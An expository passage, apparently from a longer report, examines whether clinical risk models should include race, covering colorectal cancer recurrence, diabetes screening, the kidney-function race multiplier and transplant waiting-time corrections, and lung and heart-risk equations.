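To see how bad records affect a predictor, suppose that 10% of people have a relative with the disease and that having one doubles their own risk from 1% to 2%.

| Quality of the records | Risk with a recorded history | Risk without one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2% | 1% | 2.0 |
| Half of the histories missing | 2% | 1.05% | 1.9 |
| Half missing, and as many entered by mistake | 1.5% | 1.06% | 1.4 |

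When family histories are missing, some higher-risk people are counted in the group without a recorded history. Mistaken entries put lower-risk people in the group with one, and both errors narrow the difference in risk between the groups. Missing histories alone have little effect, because the few people with unrecorded histories are far outnumbered by those who have no affected relative.

Missing family histories, which Zink and colleagues emphasize, cannot explain the whole difference. If family history mattered equally for both races, and half of the Black participants without a record had an affected relative, the ratio for Black participants would still be about 1.3. Mistaken answers probably play a part, and chance may too, since the estimate for Black participants has a margin of error from 0.72 to 1.29. Zink and colleagues accept that other effects may contribute. Their finding held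 when they added income, education and health insurance to the model, and when they treated "don't know" answers differently.

The race-aware model can predict better whatever the reason. But a health system needs to know the reason before choosing a remedy, because more careful interviews would help only if bad records are the cause.

### Watching for cancer that comes back

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, asked how much of a model should vary by race. They studied 4,230 patients of a large California health system who had surgery for colorectal cancer between 2008 and 2013. The cancer returned within three years in 9.5% of white patients, 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients. Doctors could use predictions of this risk to decide who needs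 intensive follow-up.

Khor and colleagues compared four designs:

- a blind model
- a simple aware model, with race and an interaction between race and the stage of the cancer
- a full-interaction model, in which the weight of every input could differ by race
- a separate model for each group

The blind model was well calibrated overall but not for Black patients, for whom its calibration slope was 1.51 (1 is ideal). A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too close together, so the model overestimated risk for the lowest-risk Black patients and underestimated it for the highest-risk ones. The simple aware model had a slope of 1.09 for Black patients.

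The researchers then assumed that doctors would offer intensive follow-up to anyone with a predicted risk above 5%. They chose a low threshold because missing a recurrence is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. The patient numbers below are rough estimates based on their published error rates.

| Group | Missed recurrences, blind model | Missed recurrences, simple aware model | Unnecessary follow-ups, blind model | Unnecessary follow-ups, simple aware model |
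|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7 | 17 | 1,400 | 1,300 |
| Black | 7 | 6 | 305 | 350 |
| Hispanic | 16 | 12 | 565 | 610 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 6 | 1 | 275 | 350 |

The models with and without race each miss about 36 recurrences. Adding race raised the predictions for minority patients and lowered them for white patients, so the model with race misses about ten fewer recurrences among minority patients and about ten more among white patients. The share of recurrences missed fell from 12.0% to 9.2% among Hispanic patients and rose from 3.1% to 7.9% among white patients. Khor and colleagues count the smaller gap between groups as a gain in fairness, though white patients whose recurrences the model with race misses might disagree.

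The researchers also calculated the net benefit, which weighs recurrences found against unnecessary follow-ups. At a 5% threshold, a doctor should be indifferent about following up a patient with a 5% risk. Of 20 such patients, one will have a recurrence and 19 will not, so finding one recurrence is worth 19 unnecessary follow-ups.

For Black patients, the simple aware model found about one more recurrence but led to about 45 more unnecessary follow-ups, so their net benefit fell from 72.5% to 70.9% of the best possible. For Hispanic patients, it found three or four more recurrences with a similar number of additional unnecessary follow-ups, and their net benefit rose from 65.2% to 66.2%. Net benefit rose for Asian and Pacific Islander patients and fell for white patients. Following up all Hispanic patients would have given them a higher net benefit, 67.5%, than any of the four models did.

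These differences depend on a few patients, and the margins of error overlap. The study supports the claim that leaving out race harms calibration for Black patients, but it does not show that including race would have led to better care for them.

The two designs that used race most did worse on several measures. The full-interaction model was less well calibrated overall than the blind model, and its slope for Asian and Pacific Islander patients was 0.58, a sign that its predictions were much too spread out. The AUC for Hispanic patients fell from 0.72 with the blind model to 0.68 with either design. Separate models missed the smallest share of Hispanic recurrences, 8.3%, but did so by flagging 86% of the Hispanic patients whose cancer did not return. Khor and colleagues attribute these results to the small size of the groups. The 490 Asian and Pacific Islander patients had about 60 recurrences,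 too few to estimate separate weights for age, stage, lymph nodes and every other input.

### Diabetes screening and a fixed threshold

Diabetes screening shows most clearly what happens to a patient near the threshold. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses data from NHANES, a federal health survey that combines interviews with laboratory tests, to estimate the diabetes risk of about 18,000 adults from their age and body mass index (BMI), with and without race. Earlier research suggests that screening is worth its cost and trouble for patients with a risk above 1.5%.

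| Patient | Blind prediction | Actual rate among similar patients | Blind model's advice | Aware model's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian, aged 30, BMI 21.5 | 1.15% | about 2% | Do not screen | Screen |
| White, aged 40, BMI 20.5 | 1.9% | 1.3% | Screen | Do not screen |

The race-blind model would leave nearly 14% of Asian patients unscreened even though they should expect to benefit, and it would screen about 9% of white patients even though they should not expect to benefit.

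Chohlas-Wood and colleagues use the same example to argue against two other popular fairness rules, one of which requires clinics to screen every group at the same rate. With accurate predictions and a single 1.5% risk threshold, clinics would screen 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. To equalize those rates, they would have to lower the threshold to about 1% for white patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. They would then screen white patients who do not need it and miss Asian patients who do.

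Requiring equal error rates has a similar effect. The single threshold misses 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and under 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. To miss 0.7% in each group, clinics would have to use a threshold of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients.

The survey's blood tests limited label bias by detecting diabetes that doctors had not diagnosed. A model trained only on doctors' diagnoses underestimated risk even though it included race, most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

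Including race in a model does not guarantee calibration in new patients either. *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms* (Cronjé, Katsiferis and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions of three published tools with national figures for new diabetes cases. The Framingham score, which leaves out race, predicted that 7% of white and 6% of Black adults surveyed in 1999–2000 would develop diabetes within eight years. The national figures were 5% and 8%. The ARIC model includes race, but on average it predicted 2.31 times as many cases as were recorded among white adults and 1.22 times as many among Black adults. The national figures count only diagnosed cases, which may explain some of the overestimates.

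### Why large errors can matter little

Two of the diabetes researchers, Madison Coots and Sharad Goel, later asked how much patients gain when a model becomes more accurate. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) studied three decisions for which American doctors had recommended models that include race: statins to prevent heart disease and strokes, drugs to prevent breast cancer, and CT scans to find lung cancer. They used NHANES data for the first two and data from a large screening trial for the third.

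They needed a blind version of each model and made one by averaging. For a patient with inputs X, such as age and blood pressure, the blind prediction is

P(disease | X) = Σ P(disease | X, race r) × P(race r | X).

The calculation runs the race-aware model once for each racial group and averages the predictions, weighting each by the share of people with the same other inputs who belong to that group. The resulting race-blind predictions were badly calibrated. For example, they underestimated the risk of heart disease and lung cancer for Black patients and overestimated the risk of breast and lung cancer for Asian patients.

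To value a decision, the researchers set the benefit of treating someone who has or will get the disease at 1, and the cost of treating anyone at c. A patient with risk r should expect to gain

r × (1 − c) − (1 − r) × c = r − c.

The threshold t is the risk at which the benefit of treatment equals its cost, so c = t. For statins, t is 7.5%. The expected gain from treatment is the patient's risk minus the threshold.

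Suppose a patient has a true risk of 20% and the blind model predicts 16%. The error is large, but both figures are above the 7.5% treatment threshold, so the patient gets statins either way and the aware model adds no benefit. If another patient has a true risk of 8.5% and a blind prediction of 7%, the aware model changes the treatment, but the gain is only 8.5% − 7.5%, or 0.01 units. A hundred such corrections are worth as much as treating one person who would otherwise have developed heart disease, leaving aside the cost of the drug.

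| Decision | Threshold | Patients with the same decision under both models | Net benefit of the blind model, per 10,000 people | Extra benefit from race, per 10,000 people | Average gain per changed decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 | 0.010 |
| Breast cancer drugs | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| Lung scans | 2% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 | 0.004 |

The last column divides the extra benefit by the number of people whose decision changed. For statins, 200 people in 10,000 get a different decision, for a total benefit of 2.0 units, or 0.01 each. The two models give most people the same advice. They differ for people close to the threshold, on average one percentage point away, who have the least to gain or lose from the decision.

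The diabetes example looks less alarming by this method. The Asian patient with a 2% risk gains 0.005 units from a screening the blind model would not have recommended, and the white patient spared an unnecessary test gains 0.002. If the 14% of Asian patients whom the blind model wrongly leaves unscreened all had a 2% risk, the aware model would produce a gain of about 7 units per 10,000 Asian patients.

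Coots and colleagues found the largest gains from including race in the groups whose risk the race-blind models misestimated most: Black patients for heart disease, Asian women for breast cancer and Hispanic patients for lung cancer. No group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 people for any disease. Small gains add up across a country, since a gain of 2 units per 10,000 people would total 10,000 units among 50 million people. But a doctor who thinks a race term harms patients' trust, or encourages false beliefs about biology, can now compare that harm with the size of the gains.

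The number depends on some strong assumptions. Coots and colleagues assumed that the race-aware models were correct, so in their framework using race can never make decisions worse on average. When Khor and colleagues tested predictions against real outcomes, the simple race-aware model had a slightly lower overall net benefit than the race-blind model (64.6% against 65.4%). NHANES also lacks data on family history of breast cancer, so Coots and colleagues assigned it to women at random, at rates of 12% for white women and 8% or 9% for the other groups. If family history is less well recorded for minority patients, as Zink and colleagues found for colorectal cancer, the 8% and 9% rates may be too low.

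Other assumptions may make race look more valuable than it is. A newly trained blind model could add proxies for race, such as social conditions, and outperform the averaged version. The American Heart Association has released heart disease equations without race. The framework also assumes that early treatment helps every group equally. If late diagnosis of a disease does more harm in one group, these figures would understate the value of knowing a patient's race.

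### When there is not enough treatment

The thresholds above are the risk levels below which treatment isn't worthwhile. A health system short of drugs or scanners has to set a higher threshold, at whatever level its supply allows, so people near that threshold have a lot to gain from treatment.

Suppose there are only enough statins for patients with a predicted risk above 12%. A Black patient has a true risk of 15% and a blind prediction of 10%, and a white patient has a true risk of 10% and a blind prediction of 13%. Under the blind model, the white patient gets the drug and gains 10% − 7.5%, or 0.025 units. Under the aware model, the Black patient gets it and gains 0.075 units. The difference is 0.05 units, five times the change for the patient at 8.5%.

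Coots and colleagues estimated that with a 12% threshold, which only the riskiest quarter of patients exceed, the aware model would bring Black patients about 80 more units per 10,000 people than the blind model, which would bring them about 533. Part of this gain would come from lower-risk Hispanic, Asian and white patients losing their priority. Rationing thus creates the same conflict over limited places that makes race so contentious in hiring and admissions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many American states developed race-aware rules to share out scarce treatments.

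People may also not want the rule that produces the most total benefit. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues described an imaginary city that can pay for only some people's rides to court. Black residents live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. Spending the money where it prevents the most missed hearings would get 730 more people to court, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half of the rides would lower that number to 710. Of 144 Americans surveyed, only 19% chose the plan that prevented the most missed hearings.

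### Separate models for small groups

Khor and colleagues' results pose a practical problem. A shared model can predict poorly for a minority group, but a separate model for that group may be trained on too few patients. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) studies both risks, using "decoupled" to mean that each group has its own model.

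Dwork and colleagues begin their argument for separate models with a worst case. Suppose a positive test signals disease in group A, a negative test signals disease in group B, and the four combinations of group and result are equally common. A model that adds points for the test result to points for group membership can get at most three of the four combinations right, so it is wrong about at least a quarter of the people. A separate model for each group makes no mistakes. They also proved that the same loss can occur with small decision trees, which can apply different rules to different groups but may be too small to include all the rules needed.

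To help small groups, they let each model borrow data. The model for a group is the one that minimizes

errors in the group + θ × errors among everyone else,

where θ is a number between 0 and 1. With θ at 0 the group has a fully separate model, and with θ at 1 everyone shares one. If a developer built a model for the 490 Asian and Pacific Islander patients in the California study and set θ to 0.1, the other 3,740 patients would count as 374. They would steady the estimates without drowning out the group's own pattern. The best θ is smaller when the group is large or differs a lot from the others, and a developer can find it by testing several values on patients left out of the training.

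Dwork and colleagues tried this on dozens of public datasets, using an arbitrary yes-or-no input in place of a protected characteristic. Their method often predicted better than a blind model and seldom much worse. Without borrowed data, the separate models did worse on a number of datasets than a shared model that included the characteristic, much as in Khor and colleagues' study. The experiments show that borrowing can work, but the groups were arbitrary, so the results are weak evidence of how much it would help real minorities.

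### Guarantees that no group is harmed

A model that is more accurate on average can still be worse for some groups. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) argued in *Fairness without Harm* that in medicine, where patients often supply sensitive facts themselves, a model should use those facts only if this is in the best interest of each group. They proposed two guarantees for cases where each group has a separate model. Under "rationality", a majority of each group should prefer its own model to one that ignores group membership. Under "envy-freeness", a majority should also prefer it to any other group's model.

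Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, turned these guarantees into a test that any aware model can undergo. Let R_g(h) be the error rate of model h for group g. Let h_g be the aware model's predictions for people who report belonging to g, and let h₀ be a blind model trained on the same data. The model passes if, for every group g and every other group g′,

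R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀) and R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_g′).

If a model fails the left-hand condition for some group, members of that group would do better to withhold their information, and if it fails the right-hand condition, they would do better to misreport it. A developer needs to train only one extra model, the blind one, to check both.

Suriyakumar and colleagues trained a model to detect sleep apnea, a breathing disorder, in 1,152 people and then added age and sex. The overall error rate fell from 20.4% to 19.4%, but the model did worse for two groups.

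| Group | People | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women aged 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men aged 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |

One cause is a model too simple for the pattern in the data. In an invented example, 25 young men and 25 old women are ill, while 24 young women and 27 old men are healthy. A model without age or sex calls everyone healthy and makes 50 mistakes. A model that adds points for being young and for being female classifies the young men and old women correctly, but it then has to call the young women ill too. It makes only 24 mistakes, but all of them are about young women, whom the first model classified correctly. An interaction term between age and sex would solve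 the problem.

On four of six clinical datasets, the most common type of model that uses protected characteristics significantly raised the error rate of at least one group. More elaborate designs did not reliably help. On one intensive-care dataset, training a separate model for each group raised the error for HIV-positive patients over 30 by about 10%, so these patients would have disclosed a sensitive diagnosis and received worse predictions.

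The same pattern appeared in a model predicting which of 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury would die in intensive care. Adding race and sex lowered the overall error rate by 1.4 percentage points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and by 1.9 points for men who were neither Black nor white. Men in the latter group would have received more accurate predictions if they had claimed to be of another race.

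A simple remedy is to give each group the predictions of whichever model serves it best, whether blind, aware or separate. A separate model cut the error rate for Black women by more than 30 percentage points, from 55.5% under the aware model. This estimate needs caution because the test set was only a fifth of the data, about 410 patients split among six groups. Choosing the best of three models on so few people tends to make the chosen model look more accurate than it is.

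Gains and harms are also harder to detect in small groups. By Suriyakumar and colleagues' formula, the number of people needed to be confident that a gain will carry over to new patients grows with the inverse square of the gain, so confirming a gain half as large takes about four times as many people. The groups most at risk of harm are often too small for a developer to detect it. Where the data show neither gain nor harm, the researchers suggest not asking which group people belong to, at least when that information is sensitive or costly to collect.

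The guarantees also apply only to groups, so a model can meet them while making worse predictions for some members of every group. They assume that people want accurate predictions, but a patient competing for a scarce drug may prefer one that is too high.

Later research has extended the idea. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) measures each group's gain as the blind model's loss minus the aware model's loss, and advises developers to reconsider using a characteristic if the gain is small or negative. It applies this measure to both predictions and their explanations. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) aims for a similar guarantee when the developer does not know who belongs to which group.

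## Kidney function: a race adjustment that delayed care for Black patients

In the cancer and diabetes studies, adding race to a model mostly raised the predicted risk of minority patients and brought them more tests. The equations that American laboratories used for two decades to estimate kidney function had the opposite effect. They increased the estimate for every Black patient, which made damaged kidneys look healthier and delayed referrals to specialists and entry to the transplant queue. American medicine has since dropped the adjustment, and transplant centers have been crediting Black patients with some of the waiting time they lost because of it.

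### From creatinine to a filtration rate

Glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly is slow and expensive, because staff must infuse a marker substance and measure how fast the kidneys clear it. Doctors therefore usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. A high creatinine level suggests slow filtration, but the level also depends on a person's muscle, diet and medicines (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023, *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*).

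The most accurate creatinine equation of its time came from a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) in 2009. For a man whose creatinine level S is above 0.9 milligrams per deciliter, it reads

estimated GFR = 141 × (S / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black.

Doubling the creatinine level cuts the estimate by 57%. A 50-year-old man with a level of 3.68 has an estimate of 18 if he is white and 20.9 (18 × 1.159) if he is Black. American patients start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20 or when they begin dialysis, and their place in the queue depends largely on waiting time. The white man therefore starts to build up waiting time, while a Black man with the same blood test must wait until his estimate falls further or he begins dialysis.

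| Equation | Estimate at a creatinine level of 3.68 | Creatinine level at which the estimate reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, patient not Black | 18.0 | 3.37 |
| 2009, Black patient | 20.9 | 3.81 |
| 2021, any patient | 19.2 | 3.56 |

A Black patient's unadjusted estimate had to fall to 17.3 before the adjusted estimate reached 20. If the patient was losing three points a year, the adjustment delayed reaching 20 by about 11 months.

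### Where the multiplier came from

The first widely used equation with a race term appeared in 1999 and drew on a trial of 1,628 patients with kidney disease. Black participants had higher creatinine levels than white participants of the same age, sex and measured GFR, so the researchers multiplied the equation's result for Black patients by a fixed number, which was 1.21 in the version laboratories adopted. They suggested that creatinine levels were higher because Black people have more muscle on average. Mohottige and colleagues found that the studies behind this suggestion used convenience samples and unvalidated measures of muscle. Nobody established why the levels differed, and diet may have played a part.

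CKD-EPI pooled ten studies with 8,254 participants. At the same age, sex and creatinine level, measured GFR was 15.9% higher on average among Black participants, so the equation multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.159. The equation was an ordinary aware model, and its estimates were right on average for both groups in the data used to build it. But those data were narrow. About 1,800 of the Black participants came from a single study of people with high blood pressure that excluded people with diabetes, and nearly half of that study's participants had incomes below $15,000 a year. When researchers tried the multiplier on people of African descent in Europe, it substantially overestimated their kidney function.

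### The race-free equation and its errors

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the race adjustment. After ten months of work, it advised every American laboratory in 2021 to adopt a new equation immediately, according to the pharmacists' review *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. CKD-EPI had produced the equation by refitting its old data without race. The new estimates fall between the old ones for Black and non-Black patients because they average over both groups.

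CKD-EPI also tested the equations on 4,050 other people with a measured GFR, 579 of them Black. The table gives the median error, in the same units as the cutoff of 20.

| Creatinine equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier simply left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, fitted again without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

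The new equation underestimates kidney function in Black patients by about as much as the old one overestimated it. It is less accurate for everyone else, and the gap in error between the groups more than doubles. On statistical accuracy alone, the old equation is better. The argument for the new one is that an estimate that is too high hides kidney failure and postpones care, while one that is too low usually leads to early monitoring. The test also provides little evidence about accuracy near the transplant cutoff, because only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30.

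Paul Williams of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory defends the old equation in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (2023). He argues that it led to the same treatment advice for Black and other patients with the same measured GFR, as a fair test should. The test data partly support him, because the old equation's racial gap was smaller, though not zero.

Testing for cystatin C could settle much of this dispute, because the level of this protein depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Yan, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, combined 12 studies with 44,721 participants. Equations that used only cystatin C, with no race term, gave estimates that were on average 0.5 too high for Black people and 0.1 too low for others. Creatinine equations ranged from 9 too high to 12.3 too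 low for Black people, depending on the study and the equation. A designer using cystatin C therefore has almost no racial error to correct, but laboratories run the test much less often.

### Giving back the waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, barred its hospitals from using race-based estimates on July 27, 2022. This protected future patients but did nothing for Black patients whose clocks had started late. The network's board therefore voted unanimously in December 2022 to correct their records, as UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* reports. (The United Network for Organ Sharing, UNOS, is the nonprofit that ran the system.)

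Under the rule, in force since January 5, 2023, hospitals search each Black candidate's old records for a test that gave an estimate above 20 with the multiplier and 20 or below without it. The network then moves the start of the patient's waiting time back to the date of that test. One woman told Good Morning America that her start date moved from April 2019 to 2015.

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues measured the effects in a 2026 study of transplants between January 2022 and June 2025. According to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026), 21,119 candidates gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting-time credit, or 51,061 years in total. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then gradually fell. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026)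 reports that 7,484 of the credited patients had received a kidney by the end of the study.

Because kidneys are scarce, extra transplants for Black patients might have meant fewer for others. The study found no significant change in the transplant rate for other candidates, who outnumbered Black candidates by more than two to one. If every extra transplant for a Black patient had come at their expense, their rate would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000 listings. The study's margin of error runs from a fall of 1.8 to a rise of 0.7, so a fall that large is unlikely. The total number of transplants was growing at the time, which softened any loss, but some patients must still have been overtaken in the queue.

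The correction gave extra waiting time to only 32% of Black candidates' listings in the first year, and the share varied widely between hospitals, Jesse Schold of the University of Colorado found (Glasgow, 2026, *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*). Some patients did not qualify, for example because their kidney disease was discovered only when they needed dialysis. Others qualified but lacked the records to prove it. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, followed 274 Black patients at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago whom UNOS had flagged for review. The hospital obtained extra time for 109 of them, an average of 2.7 years each, but could not find a qualifying laboratory result for 104. Of the rest, 26 already had a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died.

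The remedy also depends on race, since a candidate whom the hospital has registered as white gets no review. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) sets out a proposal to the network's board that hospitals keep written procedures for confirming each candidate's race, because a wrong entry can set a patient back years. The waiting-time rule is also in tension with federal policy. The Federalist (2026), a conservative outlet, quotes a Medicare rule under which transplant decisions "should not be made on the basis of race". The waiting-time rule was still in place when the Medicare rule took effect in July 2026. Defenders of the waiting-time rule can say that it uses race only to undo an earlier use of race.

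Hospitals' choice of race-free equation also matters. The kidney specialist Elaine Ku compared the equations for patients who join the transplant list before dialysis. UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds* reports that the creatinine equation was expected to narrow the racial gap in waiting time the most, while a gap remained under the equation that adds cystatin C. Yet the combined equation is more accurate. The creatinine equation helps because it underestimates Black patients' kidney function, so they reach the cutoff of 20 sooner, as if the network had set a more generous cutoff for them. Kleinberg and colleagues would advise using accurate estimates and openly setting a different cutoff, and an earlier study by Ku suggested that listing Black patients at slightly higher kidney function might make access fairer. But an explicit racial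 cutoff would invite a lawsuit. The inaccurate equation gives a similar result without naming race, much like the admissions formulas that Fryer and colleagues studied.

### Doses, donors and diagnoses

A filtration estimate feeds many decisions besides transplants, and in some of them a low figure hurts. Oncologists set the dose of carboplatin, a chemotherapy drug, with the formula

dose in milligrams = target exposure × (GFR + 25).

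For a 60-year-old Black man with a creatinine level of 1.2, the 2009 equation estimates a GFR of 75 and the 2021 equation estimates 69. At a target exposure of 5, his dose of a cancer drug falls from about 501 to 471 milligrams, while the dose for a white man with the same creatinine level rises from 450 to 471. If the old estimates were right, the Black patient now gets too little of the drug and the white patient too much. The new equation can also move patients across treatment cutoffs. Doctors should not give the diabetes drug metformin to patients with a GFR below 30, and a Black patient whose old estimate was 31 now has an estimate of about 29.

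Living kidney donors need healthy kidneys, so a low estimate of kidney function can rule out a willing relative. One of the studies that Yan and colleagues reviewed covered 637 potential donors in California, 37 of them Black. Without its race multiplier, the 2009 equation underestimated the Black volunteers' GFR by an average of 12.3 points. With that error, a volunteer with a true GFR of 90 would have an estimate of about 78, and a center that wanted at least 80 might turn her away. Centers measure filtration more directly before they accept a donor, so a low estimate does the most harm if it ends the evaluation before that measurement.

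Removing race from the score used to rank deceased donors' kidneys appears to have helped. The score predicts how long a transplant will last, and until 2024 the network's formula gave a worse score to kidneys from Black donors. Such kidneys do fail sooner on average, but Jayaraman, Crouse and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer in Precision Nephrology*, cite studies that attribute this to variants of the APOL1 gene and not to Black ancestry. The race multiplier penalized every Black donor for variants that only some of them carry. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* reports that after the change, the share of Black donors' kidneys that surgeons used rose from 66.9% to 71.5%, while the share for other donors rose from 70.1% to 72.1%. The share of Black donors' kidneys in the worst-scoring category fell from 36% to 20%. The 2024 revision also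 stopped counting hepatitis C against a kidney, so removing race explains only part of the improvement.

The new equation also changes who is diagnosed with chronic kidney disease. Doctors make the diagnosis when the estimate stays below 60 or when protein leaks into the urine. Williams cites a projection that 5.51 million white and other non-Black adults would lose the diagnosis, and perhaps the treatment that slows the disease, while more Black adults would be diagnosed. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* reports the same pattern on a small scale in a Dutch cohort. Diagnoses rose among participants of African Surinamese and Ghanaian origin and fell among the rest, although the old and new equations agreed for about 99% of people.

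According to the review *CYSTATIN C*, the federation of European laboratory specialists still supports the 2009 equation without separate values for Black patients, partly because Europe has fewer of them, and recommends more use of cystatin C. Using the equation this way keeps estimates accurate for the majority, but in the American test data it was the worst option for Black participants, whose estimates were 7.1 too low.

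### Lung and heart equations

Lung tests also had a race adjustment that hid disease, but by a different mechanism. A patient blows into a device, and software compares the volume of air with the volume expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. For decades, the expected volume was lower for Black patients. Suppose it is 3.5 liters for a white patient and 3.0 for a Black patient, a race-neutral equation uses 3.25 for both, and doctors treat anything under 80% of the expected volume as impaired.

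| Patient | Volume | Share of expected, race-specific | Share of expected, race-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.5 liters | 83% (normal) | 77% (impaired) |
| White | 2.7 liters | 77% (impaired) | 83% (normal) |

The American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral equations for lung function in 2023. In a 2024 New England Journal of Medicine article, James Diao, Arjun Manrai and colleagues estimated that the change would raise diagnoses of one broad type of lung impairment, in which the airways are not blocked, by 141% among Black Americans and lower them by 69% among white Americans. They also estimated that yearly disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans. Equations with and without race predicted symptoms, illness and death about equally well.

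Some newly diagnosed patients do not benefit. Some jobs, such as firefighting, require healthy lungs, and a surgeon may refuse to remove a tumor from someone whose lungs look weak. The race-neutral values may therefore make Black people less likely to get such a job or surgery, and white people more likely.

Doctors changed the heart-risk equations in a third way, by replacing the whole model as well as the race term. From 2013, American guidelines used the pooled cohort equations, which had separate formulas for Black and white patients. These were based on studies that enrolled people between 1968 and 1990, the physician LaShyra Nolen writes in Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*. *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension* (Siddique, Evans and colleagues, 2023) lists other flaws. Few Black participants had heart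 attacks or strokes during the studies, so the formula for Black patients probably fitted chance patterns. The method ignored the risk of dying from another cause first, which would overstate heart risk more for Black patients. Hispanic, Asian and Native American patients had no formula of their own.

In March 2026, new guidelines replaced these formulas with the PREVENT equations, which leave out race. Researchers built the equations from the records of 6 million people. The equations include kidney function and diabetes, and can also include a patient's zip code. Nolen concludes that the science became more accurate once race was gone. The comparison cannot prove that removing race improved accuracy, because the data, the other inputs and the method changed at the same time. Zip code is also a proxy for race, so PREVENT may recover some of the information the race term supplied.

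PREVENT estimates a lower risk for most people than the old equations did. Diao, Manrai and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 14 million fewer American adults would qualify for statins if doctors kept the old thresholds. Many people would avoid a drug they do not need, but others would have heart attacks that statins could have prevented. Guideline writers can offset this by lowering the threshold for everyone, which requires no information about race.

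### Objections to race as an input, and the reply

Critics of these equations object first that race is a social construct and not a biological one, as the two kidney societies declared in March 2021. People in the same racial category differ widely in ancestry, diet, income and muscle, yet the multiplier raised every Black patient's estimate by 15.9%. Defenders can answer that every input in a prediction works through averages. The 2021 equation still treats men and women differently, though many women are more muscular than many men. But sex has a well-understood link to muscle, whereas nobody showed what the race term stood for.

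Records of race are also unreliable. In the 1999 trial, staff assigned race by looking at participants' skin color, and the analysis counted 87 Hispanic, 17 Asian and 23 other participants as white. Mohottige and colleagues point out that "Black" may mean something different in France, where some of the later participants lived, than in the United States. Nolen describes guessing patients' race, or asking them awkwardly, because the heart calculator offered only "Black, White, or other". A patient with one Black and one white parent could get a kidney estimate 16% higher if the person filling in the form recorded them as Black rather than white.

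The third objection concerns what doctors learn from the tool. A student who learns an equation that treats Black kidneys separately may conclude that Black bodies work differently and carry that idea into unrelated decisions. Nolen gives the example of blood pressure guidelines that suggested different treatment for Black patients until 2025, partly because of a theory about salt and survival on slave ships. She writes that some doctors still follow them. The muscle explanation outlasted the thin evidence for it by two decades, though a calculator's effect on beliefs is hard to measure.

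Removing race can also do harm, as the colorectal cancer studies found. Siddique and colleagues, who developed a checklist for judging clinical models, acknowledge that removing race has made some models more biased. They would accept race in a predictive model if its designers explain why it is there, for instance to improve calibration where disease rates differ, but not in a model meant to explain causes. Nine outside experts rated the checklist's draft questions out of 10. They disagreed most about whether a model should avoid using race as a stand-in for something researchers could measure better, a question that scored 7.5 on average.

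The kidney cases give a stronger reason to ask that question than the vote did. Testing for cystatin C or APOL1 gene variants replaces race with something closer to the cause, so doctors can treat two Black patients differently when their bodies differ. Where no such measurement exists, as with unrecorded family histories of cancer, dropping race leaves the error in place. A designer then has to ask which mistake hurts patients more. Underestimates are worse for a screening test, where a high estimate leads to care, and overestimates are worse for kidney function, where a high estimate keeps patients from getting it.

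### What Section 1557 asks of hospitals

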